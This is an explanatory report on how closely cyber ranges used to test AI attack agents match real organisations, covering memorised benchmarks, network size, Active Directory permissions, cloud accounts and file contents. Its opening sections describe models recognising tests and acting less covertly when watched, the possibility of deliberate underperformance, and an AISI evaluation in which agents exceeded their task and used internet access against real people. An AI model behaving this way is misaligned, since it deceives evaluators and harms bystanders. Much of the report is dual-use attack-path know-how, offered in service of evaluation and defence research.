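Prior knowledge is welcome in a human trainee, but an AI agent may have already read the solution to a public puzzle, and its score then overstates its skill. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article from the Italian technology company noze, reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits, and 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memory could explain some of this gap, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the two scores don't show how much of the 100% came from memory. Private ranges reduce the problem, though evaluators' published descriptions of them could end up in the training data of later models.

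An agent also doesn't tire or get bored, so it can try a thousand passwords or read every file in a shared folder until it runs out of tokens. Large networks are difficult for it in a different way. Long runs on The Last Ones rely on compaction, which condenses the earlier record so that the agent can continue, but could lose a useful detail. Clutter that would only annoy a trainee is therefore worth including when measuring agents. Monitoring matters too, because patient trial and error has no consequences on a range without alerts but might get an agent caught in a real company.

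Finally, an agent may realise it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had leading models judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. Current models are much more capable and can probably tell the difference more often.

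How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The agents on AISI's ranges are told to attack, so recognising a test need not change what they do, unless a model deliberately performs badly. It matters more when the evaluator wants to know whether a model would attack without being asked. In another 2025 study, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly, for example by hiding information from their users. A model that recognises a range might therefore behave better there than elsewhere.

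It is unclear how much a more realistic range would reduce agents' recognition that they are being tested. Adding ordinary users and clutter, and not planting an attack route, would remove some clues. But an instruction to take over a company's network would still be a strong clue, as would an internet connection that never works.

Restoring the internet connection is dangerous, however. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had internet access because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, they went beyond their task and used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. Keeping the models offline, as on Zero Energy, makes a test safer but less like a real attack, in which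 the intruder can look things up and download tools.

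## How closely do a range's size, layout and software match a real organisation's?

Ranges for AI agents are usually much smaller than the networks of large organisations. The best-documented ones have about 7 to 50 hosts, while a single university department can have thousands. How much this matters is less clear, because ranges with the same number of hosts can be very different to attack.

### Why counting hosts isn't enough

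Two ranges can each have about 50 hosts but differ in layout. One belongs to MHBench, a set of 40 test networks described in *Incalmo* (2025), a paper on an AI system that carries out authorised attacks. This range imitates the network of Equifax, the American credit agency that had a large data breach in 2017. It has two web servers and 48 databases, and one web server holds a file with credentials for all the databases, so an intruder who finds the file can reach nearly everything. The other range, the largest network size in *RangeFactory*, has a chain of three vulnerable machines and about 47 others that give an intruder no route to other machines.

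Size doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two commercial exercise networks without defenders. The agent took over the larger network, with about 20 hosts, in 4 hours 11 minutes, but needed about 48 hours over five sessions for the smaller one, with about 15. The smaller network belonged to two organisations with separate directory services, so the agent had to find two routes. The times are only roughly comparable, because the researchers also used the sessions to test different agent set-ups.

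GOAD, a free practice lab with five virtual machines, is one of the smallest labs but may be the most lifelike. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), a review of AI systems for penetration testing, rates GOAD as closer to a real Active Directory network than the single-host and containerised testbeds it considers.

### Measuring a small range

An emulation of the surveyors' office has 20 hosts on four subnets. Suppose the agent starts on one surveyor's laptop and has to copy the payroll from the accounts database. The surveyor's account can't open it, but the builders left the backup account's password on the file server. The intended route runs from the laptop to the file server and then to the accounts database.

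The share of off-path hosts is the fraction of machines that are not on any intended route. Three of the 20 are on this route, so the share is 17/20, or 85%. If the builders added a second route through the backup server, the share would fall to 80%.

Reachability is the fraction of possible connections that the network allows. Four subnets make 12 ordered pairs, because a firewall can allow connections in one direction but not the other. Suppose the firewall lets the surveyors' subnet open connections to both server subnets, and the administrator's subnet open connections to all three others. It also lets the web and mail servers connect to the internal servers, so that the mail server can check passwords against the directory. Six of the 12 pairs are then allowed, or 50%. Counting hosts instead gives 264 of 380 ordered pairs, or 69%, which is higher because machines on the same subnet can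 always reach each other. On a flat network both figures would be 100%.

The length of the shortest route is the smallest number of machines that an intruder has to control in turn, including the first and last. Here it is three. The firewall would allow a route of two, because the laptop can connect directly to the accounts database, but the surveyor's account doesn't have permission to read it. The builders therefore need to know the permissions and weaknesses, as well as the network diagram, to calculate the length. If the software has flaws they don't know about, their answer is only an upper limit.

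Machine roles and operating systems can be measured by counting. The office has twelve surveyors' computers and one each of eight other kinds of machine, so it has nine roles, and the most common accounts for 60% of the 20 hosts. If the web server, mail server and log collector run Linux and the rest run Windows, 85% of hosts run Windows and 15% run Linux.

The distribution of software versions takes more work because every product needs a separate count. If eight of the surveyors' computers have the current release of Windows, three have the one before, and one has a release that no longer gets security updates, the shares are 67%, 25% and 8%. The builder would do the same for the browser, the office programs and the database.

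### Published ranges beside real networks

The table below applies these measures where figures are available. Dante is a commercial practice lab from Hack The Box, and Enterprise A is another MHBench network. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, built ADS-24 on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's range to test automated defenders. *AEGIS* (2026) describes the office network of CIDeX 2025, a large defence exercise. The last row is the live network on which *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people.

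| Network | Hosts | Subnets | Off-path hosts | Machines on the route | Kinds of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyors' office (imagined) | 20 | 4 | 85% | 3 | Nine roles, 17 Windows and 3 Linux |
| *RangeFactory*, smallest size | About 7 | 3 tiers | About 57% | 3 | Containers |
| *RangeFactory*, largest size | About 50 | 3 tiers | About 94% | 3 | Containers |
| *AgentCyberRange*, eight ranges | 15–23 each | 3–7 each | 67–83% | 3–6 | Containers |
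| MHBench, Equifax replica | 50 | 2 | 2% | 2 | 2 web servers, 48 databases |
| MHBench, Enterprise A | 30 | 3 | 0% | 3 or 4 | 10 web servers, 10 employee machines, 10 databases |
| Dante | 15 | 2 | – | – | Mostly Linux, some Windows |
| The Last Ones | About 20 | 4 | – | – | – |
| ADS-24 | 37 | 4 | – | – | Mostly Windows, including 16 staff computers |
| CIDeX 2025, office network | 46 | 4 | – | – | 37 Windows, 4 Linux, 5 network appliances |
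| University computer science networks | About 8,000 | 12 | No planted route | No planted route | Mostly Unix, some embedded devices, few Windows |

The ranges are closer to the university in number of subnets than in hosts per subnet. The university averages about 670 hosts per subnet, while *AgentCyberRange* has four. An agent scanning a subnet would therefore find only a few machines in the range but could find hundreds at the university. Some real networks are larger still, such as that of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which has released 58 days of logs covering 17,684 computers. Small firms have little reason to publish their inventories, so it's harder to check whether a 20-host range resembles a 20-host office.

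The off-path share varies more than any other measure in the table. In *AgentCyberRange*, 113 of the 156 hosts (72%) are off-path. Enterprise A has no off-path hosts, because every machine is a target or a step towards one.

Enterprise A also has very little variety. An attacker has at most four kinds of machine to choose from, and the ten web servers share one flaw. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an AI defender on one of these servers hardly helped, because the attacker could use the other nine. The attacker captured 18 of 30 targets, compared with 20 when there was no defender.

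Ranges also differ in how traffic can move between subnets. The 30 program-generated networks in MHBench allow all traffic in both directions between linked subnets. *AgentCyberRange* restricts traffic between subnets to a few machines that belong to more than one of them, so the agent has to find and control those machines first. Either arrangement can be realistic, since some real networks are badly divided, but an evaluator should report which one the agent faced.

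How well a range's operating systems match depends on the organisation it is compared with. About 80% of the hosts in the CIDeX network run Windows, which seems plausible for an office. *AgentCyberRange* omits attacks on Windows domains (groups of machines that a Microsoft directory manages) and builds its hosts from containers, lightweight packages that usually run Linux. Its hosts are closer to the university's mix but a poor match for most offices.

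### Software versions

Real organisations usually run several versions of the same software. Some machines have the current release, others have an older one because an old program depends on it or nobody has got round to replacing it, and a few have software that its maker no longer supports.

Windows is the easiest example. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, although organisations can pay for up to three more years of security updates. According to the web statistics company StatCounter, Windows 11 overtook Windows 10 in July 2025, with a little over half of the page views from desktop Windows computers, while Windows 10 still had more than 40%. These figures cover visits from homes as well as offices to websites that use StatCounter's tracking code, and exclude nearly all servers. In September 2025 the security company Kaspersky found Windows 10 on about 60%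 of the corporate devices that send it data. That figure is closer to an organisation's fleet, but it covers only Kaspersky's customers, and the United States had banned the company's products the year before. Both companies' figures are more than a year old, and the share of Windows 10 has probably fallen. They also don't show how recently each machine was patched, which matters because a Windows 11 machine without recent patches may be easier to attack than a Windows 10 machine with them.

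Range builders often create many machines from one image, a saved disk with the operating system and programs already installed. *Emulytics™ at Sandia National Laboratories* (Urias, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2015) describes a platform that could run tens of thousands of hosts, partly by starting many virtual machines from the same image. Scripts can give each copy its own address, settings and applications, but every copy has the same flaws unless the builders also vary the software versions.

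If a flaw affects only the two older releases of Windows in the surveyors' office, four of the twelve computers have it and an intruder has to find one of them. In a range built from a single image, either all twelve have the flaw, which makes the range too easy, or none does, which closes the route.

Containers on the same computer normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so they are more alike than they may look. The hosts in *AgentCyberRange* may have very different applications, but in the published experiments they ran on one Linux server, so they presumably had the same kernel version.

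*RangeFactory* includes varied software, with 122 products and with flaws that became public between 2010 and 2026. However, it chose these versions because an attack on them works, so the mix shows which old software makes a usable exercise, not how common that software is in real organisations.

A small range can't copy a real distribution exactly. With twelve staff computers, each one is about 8% of the total, so a software release that 2% of real machines have will be either missing or about four times too common. Evaluators who build several ranges can avoid this by putting one such machine in every fourth range, which gives one machine in 48, or about 2%.

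How much software versions matter depends on the attack route. Claude Opus 4.6 took over the larger of the two commercial networks using default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, without exploiting any software flaw, so different versions might not have changed the result. In *RangeFactory*, every step exploits a known flaw, so the versions determine whether an attack route exists.

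### What ranges tend to leave out

The most important omission is probably cloud services. Zero Energy has none, and *AgentCyberRange* excludes attacks on cloud accounts and permissions. If staff sign in to email and documents through an outside provider, an intruder with the right session token may never need to touch the office network. A range with only local machines can't test whether an agent would notice that route.

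Laptops in a range usually behave like desktops. In a real organisation, staff take laptops home and connect them through outside networks, and the laptops miss updates while they are switched off. Printers in a range are often ordinary computers standing in for the real devices. In the Sandia network, the endpoints that represent workstations, servers and printers are all Windows or Linux hosts. Such a host can appear in a network scan where a printer would, but it doesn't have a printer's own software, or the stored password that some office printers use to save scans to a shared folder.

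Some ranges include build systems (which compile and test a company's code automatically), internal wikis and AI applications. *AgentCyberRange* has all three, and in one of its ranges the intended route passes through a wiki, a code repository and a build server. These machines are useful to an intruder because they connect to many other systems and because staff record information in them. Enterprise A has only web servers, employee machines and databases, so an agent that is good at reading a company's documentation has little chance to use that skill.

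### Can a small network stand in for a large one?

The case for a small range, as with training people, is that only the decisions matter. An intruder who faces ten identical web servers learns nothing from the second, so one should be enough, and builders can spend the money they save on variety.

Nyberg and colleagues found some support for this in ADS-24. Before each run, they randomly removed machines from a set of three, including the print host, that were not on the attacker's shortest route. This made no significant difference to any of the automated defenders. But they removed at most three of the 37 machines, and ran only about 30 episodes per defender.

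*RangeFactory* provides a better test of the effect of network size, using four AI models as attackers. It placed the same attack chains in networks of about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts. From the smallest network to the largest, each model's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and the median number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and that of the weakest model, GPT-5.6-Luna, fell from 29.0% to 19.2%. The models ranked in the same order at every size, so a small network would have been enough to rank them, but it would have overstated their success rates and understated the number of tool calls they needed in larger networks.

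The test probably understates the effect of size on finding a way in, because the agents already knew the network's layout and which services had which flaws, and so didn't have to search for them. But the one-hour limit may explain part of the fall, since at the largest size two models' median runs lasted an hour or slightly more. The results also can't be extrapolated to 8,000 hosts. Kimi K3 lost 3.5 points when the network grew by five hosts, 3.4 when it grew by another 19 and 3.7 when it grew by 19 more.

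The weak point in this argument is that builders have to know which decisions a large network poses before they can shrink it. One of those decisions is where to look, which gets harder with every machine that doesn't help the attacker. Large networks also contain rare flaws that a small sample will probably miss. If one host in 1,000 has a certain misconfiguration, a network of 8,000 hosts will almost certainly contain it, probably on about eight of them, but a faithful 20-host sample has only a 2% chance of including it. On the university network, most of the flaws that ten professionals found were reported by only one or two of them, which suggests that there were many more to find. *Hackers or Hallucinators* concludes that existing multi-host benchmarks can't yet support claims about large company networks, because they are too small, too simple and too static.

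Running many small ranges would solve part of the problem. Four hundred offices of 20 hosts have as many machines as the university network and would contain about as many copies of the rare misconfiguration. But some routes depend on two rare misconfigurations in the same network. If each occurs independently on one host in 1,000, the chance that any of the 400 offices has both is only about one in seven, whereas the large network almost certainly has both.

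## How realistic are the accounts, permissions and directory services in test networks?

Test directories usually run the same software as real ones but give people unrealistic permissions. A builder can install Active Directory in an afternoon, but filling it with accounts whose rights look like the result of years of hiring, promotions and hurried fixes is much harder. Researchers who compared generated directories with a real one found that older tools spread the routes to full control too evenly. A newer tool came closer but gave people too many sign-ins.

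### What a directory holds

*ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024), a paper on a program that generates artificial directories, lists six basic kinds of object in Active Directory: users, computers, groups, domains, organisational units and group policy objects. A domain contains all the others. Organisational units are folders that usually follow departments or offices, and group policy objects are bundles of settings that apply to the contents of a folder. Members of a group inherit its permissions, and a group can belong to another group. Large directories can hold millions of objects, so administrators usually give a group control over a whole folder instead of granting rights one at a time.

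An intruder may get further with an account than its own permissions allow, because the account may administer a machine where someone more powerful has an open session, and whoever controls the machine may be able to act as that person. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025), a report from a company that sells directory security tools, distinguishes an access graph, which records who may use what, from an attack graph, which records how control of one identity leads to control of others. The company has found organisations where every ordinary user was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used those rights.

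Both kinds of graph have accounts, groups and machines as nodes and rights as edges. Each edge has a direction, because one account can control another without being controlled by it. SpecterOps's BloodHound tool draws the attack graph from a directory's data. Defenders often sort the nodes into tiers. Tier 0 contains the nodes that can control everything else, including Domain Admins, a group with full control over all the objects in its domain.

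### Ten nodes from the surveyors' office

For example, part of the surveyors' directory contains five accounts (the surveyors Ana, Ben and Clara, the administrator Dilip, and the backup account), four groups and one machine.

| From | To | Reason for the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Surveyors | Member |
| Ben | Surveyors | Member |
| Clara | Surveyors | Member |
| Ben | Project Leads | Member |
| Project Leads | Server Support | Member (one group inside another) |
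| Server Support | File server | Administers it |
| Backup account | File server | Administers it |
| File server | Dilip | Dilip has an open session there |
| Dilip | Domain Admins | Member |

The share of accounts with a route to top privilege is the proportion of ordinary accounts from which a chain of edges leads to Domain Admins. Ben has such a chain, through Project Leads, Server Support, the file server and Dilip. The backup account has a shorter one. Ana and Clara have none, because no edges lead on from the Surveyors group. The share is therefore 2 out of 4, or 50%.

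One edge can change this figure a great deal. If someone makes Surveyors a member of Project Leads to save time, Ana and Clara both gain a route and the share rises to 100%. If Dilip instead stops signing in to the file server, it falls to zero, although nobody has changed a permission. The measure therefore depends on when someone collects the data. In a doctoral thesis from the University of Adelaide, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) criticises earlier models for treating the graph as static when real directories change constantly.

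Several other measures help to compare a test directory with a real one. Group nesting depth is the number of groups in the longest chain in which each group belongs to the next. It is two here, for Project Leads and Server Support. The distribution of rights per account shows how much each account controls, directly or through groups. An average can hide a few very powerful accounts. The stale account rate is the share of accounts that nobody has used for a chosen period, such as six months. Service accounts, which belong to programs, need a count and a separate distribution of rights, because they can have rights that most staff lack. For example, the surveyors' backup account administers the file server, while Ana and Clara administer nothing. Patton and Metcalf (2025), who work for two identity security companies, include group nesting, over-privileged accounts and the access of service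 accounts in their list of critical gaps.

Naming habits are harder to measure, but a builder can at least count how many account names follow the most common pattern and how many other patterns exist. A company that has bought two others may well have three patterns. Names matter more for AI agents than for the algorithms that researchers usually run on directory graphs, because a language model can guess what an account called "svc-backup" does before checking any permissions.

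### Building a directory by hand or at random

GOAD, the practice lab with five virtual machines, has a hand-built directory. In *Game Of Active Directory v2*, its creator, Mayfly277, describes a parent domain, a child domain and a third domain in a separate forest (a set of domains under common administration). The lab uses real Windows servers, so trust between the domains works as it would in a company. A person can also deliberately design combinations that an automatic generator might not produce.

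GOAD has far more weaknesses than a typical office of five servers would. The lab's documentation, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, recommends it for practising individual techniques and warns that the number of vulnerabilities makes it too easy as a challenge. That suits a trainee, but an AI agent's success on GOAD is weak evidence about how it would perform on directories where most attack routes are closed. The domains and servers also have names from *Game of Thrones*, such as "sevenkingdoms" and "castelblack". GOAD is public and popular, so a model that has read about it in training could probably recognise the lab from a single server name.

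Populating a directory at random solves the problem of scale. Kearney's 2013 series on a Microsoft blog, *Building a Demo Active Directory*, showed administrators how to create groups named after cities and divisions and then put users into randomly chosen ones. Secframe's *BadBlood* does this on a larger scale, filling a working domain with thousands of users, groups, computers and permissions. Secframe describes the output as similar to a real-world domain.

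Randomly generated directories resemble real ones mostly in the number and kinds of object they contain. Suppose a script puts each of 1,000 users into five of 100 groups at random, and one of those groups administers the servers. About 50 people will then be server administrators, including receptionists, accountants and engineers. A real company might have eight, nearly all from the IT department, plus a former member of that department whose access was never removed. An agent's ability to infer who is likely to have which rights is therefore no help in the random directory.

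BadBlood also produces a different directory on every run. This is useful for training, but an evaluator who wants to compare two models has to save one directory and restore it before each attempt.

### Generating a graph

Graph generators usually produce a file that lists nodes and edges, without any machines for an agent to sign in to. Their main use is therefore to test algorithms that find or close routes. Building a live directory from the output would take further software.

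The older generators are simple. According to *Catch Me if You Can* (2023), a paper by Ngo and two colleagues on placing decoys, DBCreator takes the number of computers as input, while ADSimulator also lets the user set the numbers of users, domain trusts, folders and policies. Nguyen and colleagues criticize both for assigning permissions at random and ignoring tiers.

ADSynth starts from the rules that Microsoft and others recommend. It creates folders and groups for each tier, department and location, then adds users to groups in their own tier. It gives administrative groups control over objects in their own tier and below, and gives each user sessions on permitted machines. Finally, it adds mistakes, with one setting for how many powerful users have sessions on lower-tier machines and another for how many ordinary users have rights over higher-tier ones. The higher these settings, the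 more careless the organisation it imitates.

Adding random mistakes to a sensible structure has the advantage that the mistakes are exceptions, as they presumably are in most organisations. The weakness is that real mistakes often have a common cause, such as a helpdesk team that signs in everywhere with the same powerful account, so they are likely to cluster around certain people and machines.

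A realistic directory still covers only one of the systems in which a company records its staff. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) presents a generator that creates a fictional company of 10 to 20,000 employees and derives the records in all its business applications from a single graph. For example, the owner of a sales deal is always a member of the sales team. Combining this method with a directory generator would give each permission a reason that an agent could discover. The paper does not compare its data with real companies' records, so it can show that the generated records agree with one another but not that they are realistic.

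### Copying a real directory

The most direct way to match a real directory is to copy it. *LudusHound* (David, 2025) describes a tool that reads BloodHound's data on a working network, identifies each computer's role and builds a replica on virtual machines in a couple of hours. The replica reproduces nested groups, excessive permissions, sessions and trust between domains, so most of the measures above should match almost automatically. The tool can also rebuild a single attack route, which saves time but removes everything else an agent would have had to search through.

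The tool also creates running machines only for the computers that the user selects. It leaves out certificate services, which some organisations use to let people sign in with digital certificates, and SCCM, Microsoft's system for managing large numbers of machines. BloodHound's graph records rights but not passwords, so a builder has to invent the passwords. Each omission can remove attack routes that exist in the original network.

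David doesn't describe a way to anonymise the replica. It would be better to replace each name with a plausible one of the same kind, used consistently, than with a number. Numbers would preserve all the edges but lose the naming habits, so an agent could no longer infer anything from "payroll-admins". Even with plausible names, an unusual structure might identify the organisation. A faithful copy would also reveal the organisation's weak points, which is a good reason not to share it.

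### Comparing a generated directory with a real one

Nguyen and colleagues compared ADSynth with one university's directory, which has about 100,000 nodes, 1.2 million edges and 30,000 users. The table gives their results for a directory of about the same size generated with ADSynth's "secure" setting. A choke point is a node on a large share of the shortest routes from ordinary users to Domain Admins.

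| Measure | University | ADSynth, secure setting | Older generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (share of possible edges that exist) | 0.00008 | 0.00012 | Higher |
| Ordinary users with a route to Domain Admins | About 0.02% | About 0.02% | – |
| Share of shortest routes through the busiest choke point | Over 80% | Over 80% | 20–40% |
| Edges to remove to close all the shortest routes | Similar to ADSynth | 29 | About 600 (ADSimulator) |
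| Most sessions for any one user | About 20 | About 20 | – |
| Sessions among the 30 busiest users | Many below 2 | All above 17 | – |

The most convincing result is that ADSynth's secure graph matches the university's on choke points. In both, most routes to the highest privileges run through a few nodes, so a defender can close those routes with a few changes. Graphs from the older generators, DBCreator and ADSimulator, have many alternative routes, so an agent would probably find one more easily on a range built from them than at the university.

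Other rows are weaker evidence. The highest number of sessions matches because ADSynth has a setting for it. The densities are harder to interpret. A graph with 1.2 million edges and 100,000 nodes has a density of 0.00012, which matches the paper's figure for ADSynth but not its figure of 0.00008 for the university. The paper may have rounded the university's node count, since the same number of edges among about 122,000 nodes would give 0.00008.

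Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that ADSynth's sessions don't match those at the university. Most people there sign in to one or two machines, teaching staff may use three or four, and a small number use ten or more. ADSynth lets users sign in to any number of permitted machines whatever their job, so a great many of them are signed in to a lot of machines. An intruder who took over one machine in the synthetic network would find unrealistically many other people's sessions on it. *Catch Me if You Can* avoids the problem in some of its experiments by adding real session data to synthetic graphs.

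A comparison with one university shows that ADSynth can imitate that university at a suitable setting, but not which setting would match a hospital or a bank. The research graphs also leave out most types of access rights. Both *Catch Me if You Can* and *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022), which trains a system to choose which edges to block, include only group membership, machine administration and sessions. SpecterOps stresses that attackers also use much narrower permissions that access reviews tend to miss.

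Unrealistic graphs have already misled research on defence. An algorithm for cutting the attacker's routes had to remove a median of about eight edges from an ADSimulator graph, but two were enough on ADSynth's graph and on the university's. Algorithms from another study, which block edges to lengthen the attacker's route, worked on the ADSimulator graph but stopped with an error on the other two. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that these algorithms generally fail on more realistic graphs.

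### What real directories look like

The university's permissions may have been unusually well managed. A share of 0.02% of its 30,000 users is about six people. By contrast, Ngo cites Atkinson (2025), who reported that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0. Verizon's annual data breach report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), reports that in 16% of the organisations whose attack graphs it covers, an intruder with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrative account or system.

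Some of the gap comes from definitions, because Tier 0 contains more targets than the Domain Admins group and a graph that includes more kinds of right will contain more routes. But definitions alone probably can't explain a 3,500-fold difference, so real directories seem to vary enormously. An evaluator who starts an agent on an account with a known route to the highest privileges has to decide whether this represents a rare case or a typical one. In a directory like the university's, only about six accounts in 30,000 have such a route, whereas in the networks that Atkinson describes, an ordinary phishing victim's account would have one.

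Larger samples exist for individual settings. Netwrix's *Active Directory Benchmark* summarises 44,561 domains with about 98.6 million users, or roughly 2,200 per domain, as of August 2025. The data come from PingCastle, a free tool that checks directories for problems such as inactive accounts and excessive privileges. Its rule on passwords that never expire flagged 44,059 domains, about 99%. A test directory in which every password expires would be very unusual. The benchmark counts affected domains, not accounts, so a builder can't learn from it how many such passwords to include. The shares are also approximate, since the count for one rule is slightly higher than the number of domains.

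Verizon's figures on passwords are more useful for this purpose. At the median, less than 1% of directory accounts had passwords that broke the complexity rules, about 4% had passwords already exposed in a breach, and about 6% shared a password with another account. In a domain with 2,200 users, 4% is 88 accounts. In the surveyors' office, which has 13 staff, the same share is about half an account, so a realistic copy would often have none.

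The condition of a directory may also depend on the organisation's size. For its *2025 Purple Knight Report* (2025), Semperis asked users of its free scanner for their first security scores, which averaged 61 out of 100. Organisations with more than 10,000 employees averaged 73 and those with up to 500 averaged 68, while the three groups in between averaged 52 to 56. Semperis suggests that large organisations score higher because they have more resources, and small ones because they have less to look after. The pattern is plausible, but Semperis invited fewer than 100 people, all keen users of its tool. The lowest scores were for directory infrastructure, a category that includes the certificate services that LudusHound leaves out.

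All these figures come from organisations that security companies or their tools had examined, which may differ from other organisations. They are still better than a guess, and a builder can use them to choose a plausible value for each setting and vary it across several cyber ranges.

### Accounts in the cloud

Many organisations connect their own directory to a cloud one, such as Microsoft's Entra ID, formerly called Azure AD. Software copies accounts from one to the other, so the same person has an identity in both, and an attack that begins in the office network can reach the cloud. BloodHound covered only Active Directory when it was released in 2016, but it now includes Entra ID and attack routes between the two.

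Most of the methods described above still cover only Active Directory. ADSynth's six kinds of object are all from Active Directory, BadBlood fills a Windows domain, and LudusHound rebuilds only Active Directory objects and permissions.

The connection often breaks the separation administrators have set up. Microsoft advises against copying privileged accounts between the two directories, because an intruder could then get around protections such as a second sign-in step. Cyber Defense Magazine reports that SpecterOps found copied privileged roles in every environment it sampled. In 70% of them, ordinary office accounts had top-tier cloud roles such as Global Administrator. The article doesn't give the sample size, so the percentages may be based on only a few organisations. Inexperience could be part of the cause, as 79% of respondents to Semperis' survey were at most somewhat familiar with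 good security practice for Entra ID.

Programs have cloud accounts too. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) quotes research from Entro Labs, another security company, which found that over 5.5% of non-human identities in Amazon's cloud were full administrators, and as many as 18% in some organisations.

A directory that looks safe on its own can be exposed once the cloud is included. In the ten-node example, Ana had no route to Domain Admins. Suppose her account also exists in Entra ID, where someone made her a Global Administrator during a software trial and forgot to remove the role. If that role counts as top privilege, the share of ordinary accounts with a route to top privilege rises from 50% to 75%, although the office directory has not changed.

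Entra ID is awkward to add to a range because Microsoft runs it on its own servers and a builder can't install a copy on an isolated network. The builder can simulate it or create a separate test organisation in the real service. The test organisation is more faithful, but it requires an internet connection, which makes tests of attacking agents riskier.

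## What should the machines in a range contain?

What an intruder learns depends on which machines their permissions let them reach and what those machines contain. The contents of a faithful range resemble those of a working office in amount and variety, and the documents agree with one another. Builders can now produce a single plausible document quite easily, but producing thousands that are consistent is much harder.

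A nearly empty machine makes an attack too easy. In the surveyors' office, the intended route depends on the backup account's password, which the builders left on the file server. If the only text file there contains the password, the agent will probably open it straight away, and would be right to infer that someone planted it. In a real office, the same file would be among years of site plans, invoices and holiday photographs.

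A lone file on an otherwise empty server works like a hint, and hints can help agents a lot. In *AgentCyberRange*, the best AI system solved 31.7% of the tasks inside company networks, and 46.3% when its instructions included more concrete hints. Nobody seems to have measured how much an empty server helps.

### How irrelevant files lengthen a search

Suppose a server holds N files, one of them useful, and an agent opens them in random order until it finds that one. The useful file is equally likely to be in any position, so the agent opens (N + 1)/2 files on average. If k files are equally useful, the average falls to (N + 1)/(k + 1), so adding a second useful file, such as another copy of a password, shortens the average search by a third.

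Agents usually search for words such as "password" instead of opening files at random. The table assumes that this search always finds the useful file. In the third column, the search also wrongly matches 1% of the other files, and in the last column it matches none of them.

| Files on the server | Opened at random | Opened after a search with 1% false matches | Opened after a search with no false matches |
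|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | About 50 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 500 | 6 | 1 |
| 10,000 | About 5,000 | 51 | 1 |
| 100,000 | About 50,000 | 501 | 1 |

If reading a file takes 1,000 tokens, a random search through 100,000 files uses about 50 million tokens, half of AISI's budget for a run on The Last Ones. The search with 1% false matches uses about half a million. In the last column, extra files make no difference, so adding 100,000 files of random words hardly makes the search harder. The irrelevant files need to contain the words that an intruder would look for.

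*Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) gives similar advice about honeyfiles, which are decoy documents that alert their owner when someone opens them. It recommends that honeyfiles mimic the topics of the real documents around them, so that an intruder who searches for those topics will find them. Irrelevant files in a range are also meant to turn up in an intruder's searches.

False passwords waste more of an agent's effort than false documents, because the agent has to try them. On a monitored network, the failed sign-ins might also reveal the agent.

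### Ordinary files

Most files on a computer are of no interest to an intruder, but their number, types, sizes, ages and folders affect how long a search takes. The best-known method for generating them comes from research on storage software. *Generating Realistic Impressions for File-System Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2009) presents a program called Impressions that fills a disk with files based on statistics from more than 60,000 Windows PCs in one large company.

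Impressions creates the folders first. It puts each new folder inside an existing one, and the probability of choosing a given folder is proportional to its number of subfolders plus two. A folder with three subfolders is therefore 2.5 times as likely to receive the next one as a folder with none, and a few branches of the tree grow large.

The program then draws a size for each file from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, with a separate rule for files above 512 MB. With the default settings, the median size works out to about 13 KB, but a few very large files raise the average to about 270 KB. The program also gives each file a type and a place in the folder tree. The 20 most common types cover about half of the files, and the rest get random three-letter extensions.

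The results match the company's PCs closely. On seven measures, including file size, type and depth, the largest gap between the generated and real cumulative distributions averaged between 0.4 and 6 percentage points. Generating 20,000 files in 4,000 folders took about eight minutes.

Agrawal and colleagues also showed that the choice of content can change the result of a comparison. They tested two programs that index a computer's files for searching. The first produced a larger index than the second when the disk contained text, but a smaller one when it contained binary files such as executables. Rankings of AI agents might also depend on content.

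For a cyber range, Impressions has several weaknesses. It names files and folders with a counter, so an agent that lists a folder learns nothing about what is in it. Its text is made of words drawn according to how common they are in English, which is enough to test an index but makes no sense to a reader. It also has no setting for file age, so unless the builder changes the dates, all 20,000 files will appear to date from the same eight minutes. A password file added the next day would then be at the top of any list sorted by date. Its statistics are more than twenty years old, and staff now keep many of their files in cloud storage.

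*File System Aging*, another paper on testing storage software, suggests a partial fix for the file dates. It simulates a long period of use before the test begins, because an empty disk gives misleading results. A range builder could likewise run simulated staff for several weeks, or set each file's dates from a history of who worked on what.

### Mail, wiki pages, tickets and code

An intruder can learn how the organisation works from some of its documents. A wiki page might describe where the backups go, and a ticket might show that an administrator once fixed a scanner by giving it his own account. Code often contains the addresses of the databases it uses, and its change history can preserve a password that someone deleted.

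These documents can also be misleading. The wiki page may describe a server that the firm replaced two years ago, and the ticket may end with Dilip removing his account from the scanner. An agent has to work out which information is still true, as a new employee would. A range with only correct, current pages doesn't test this skill.

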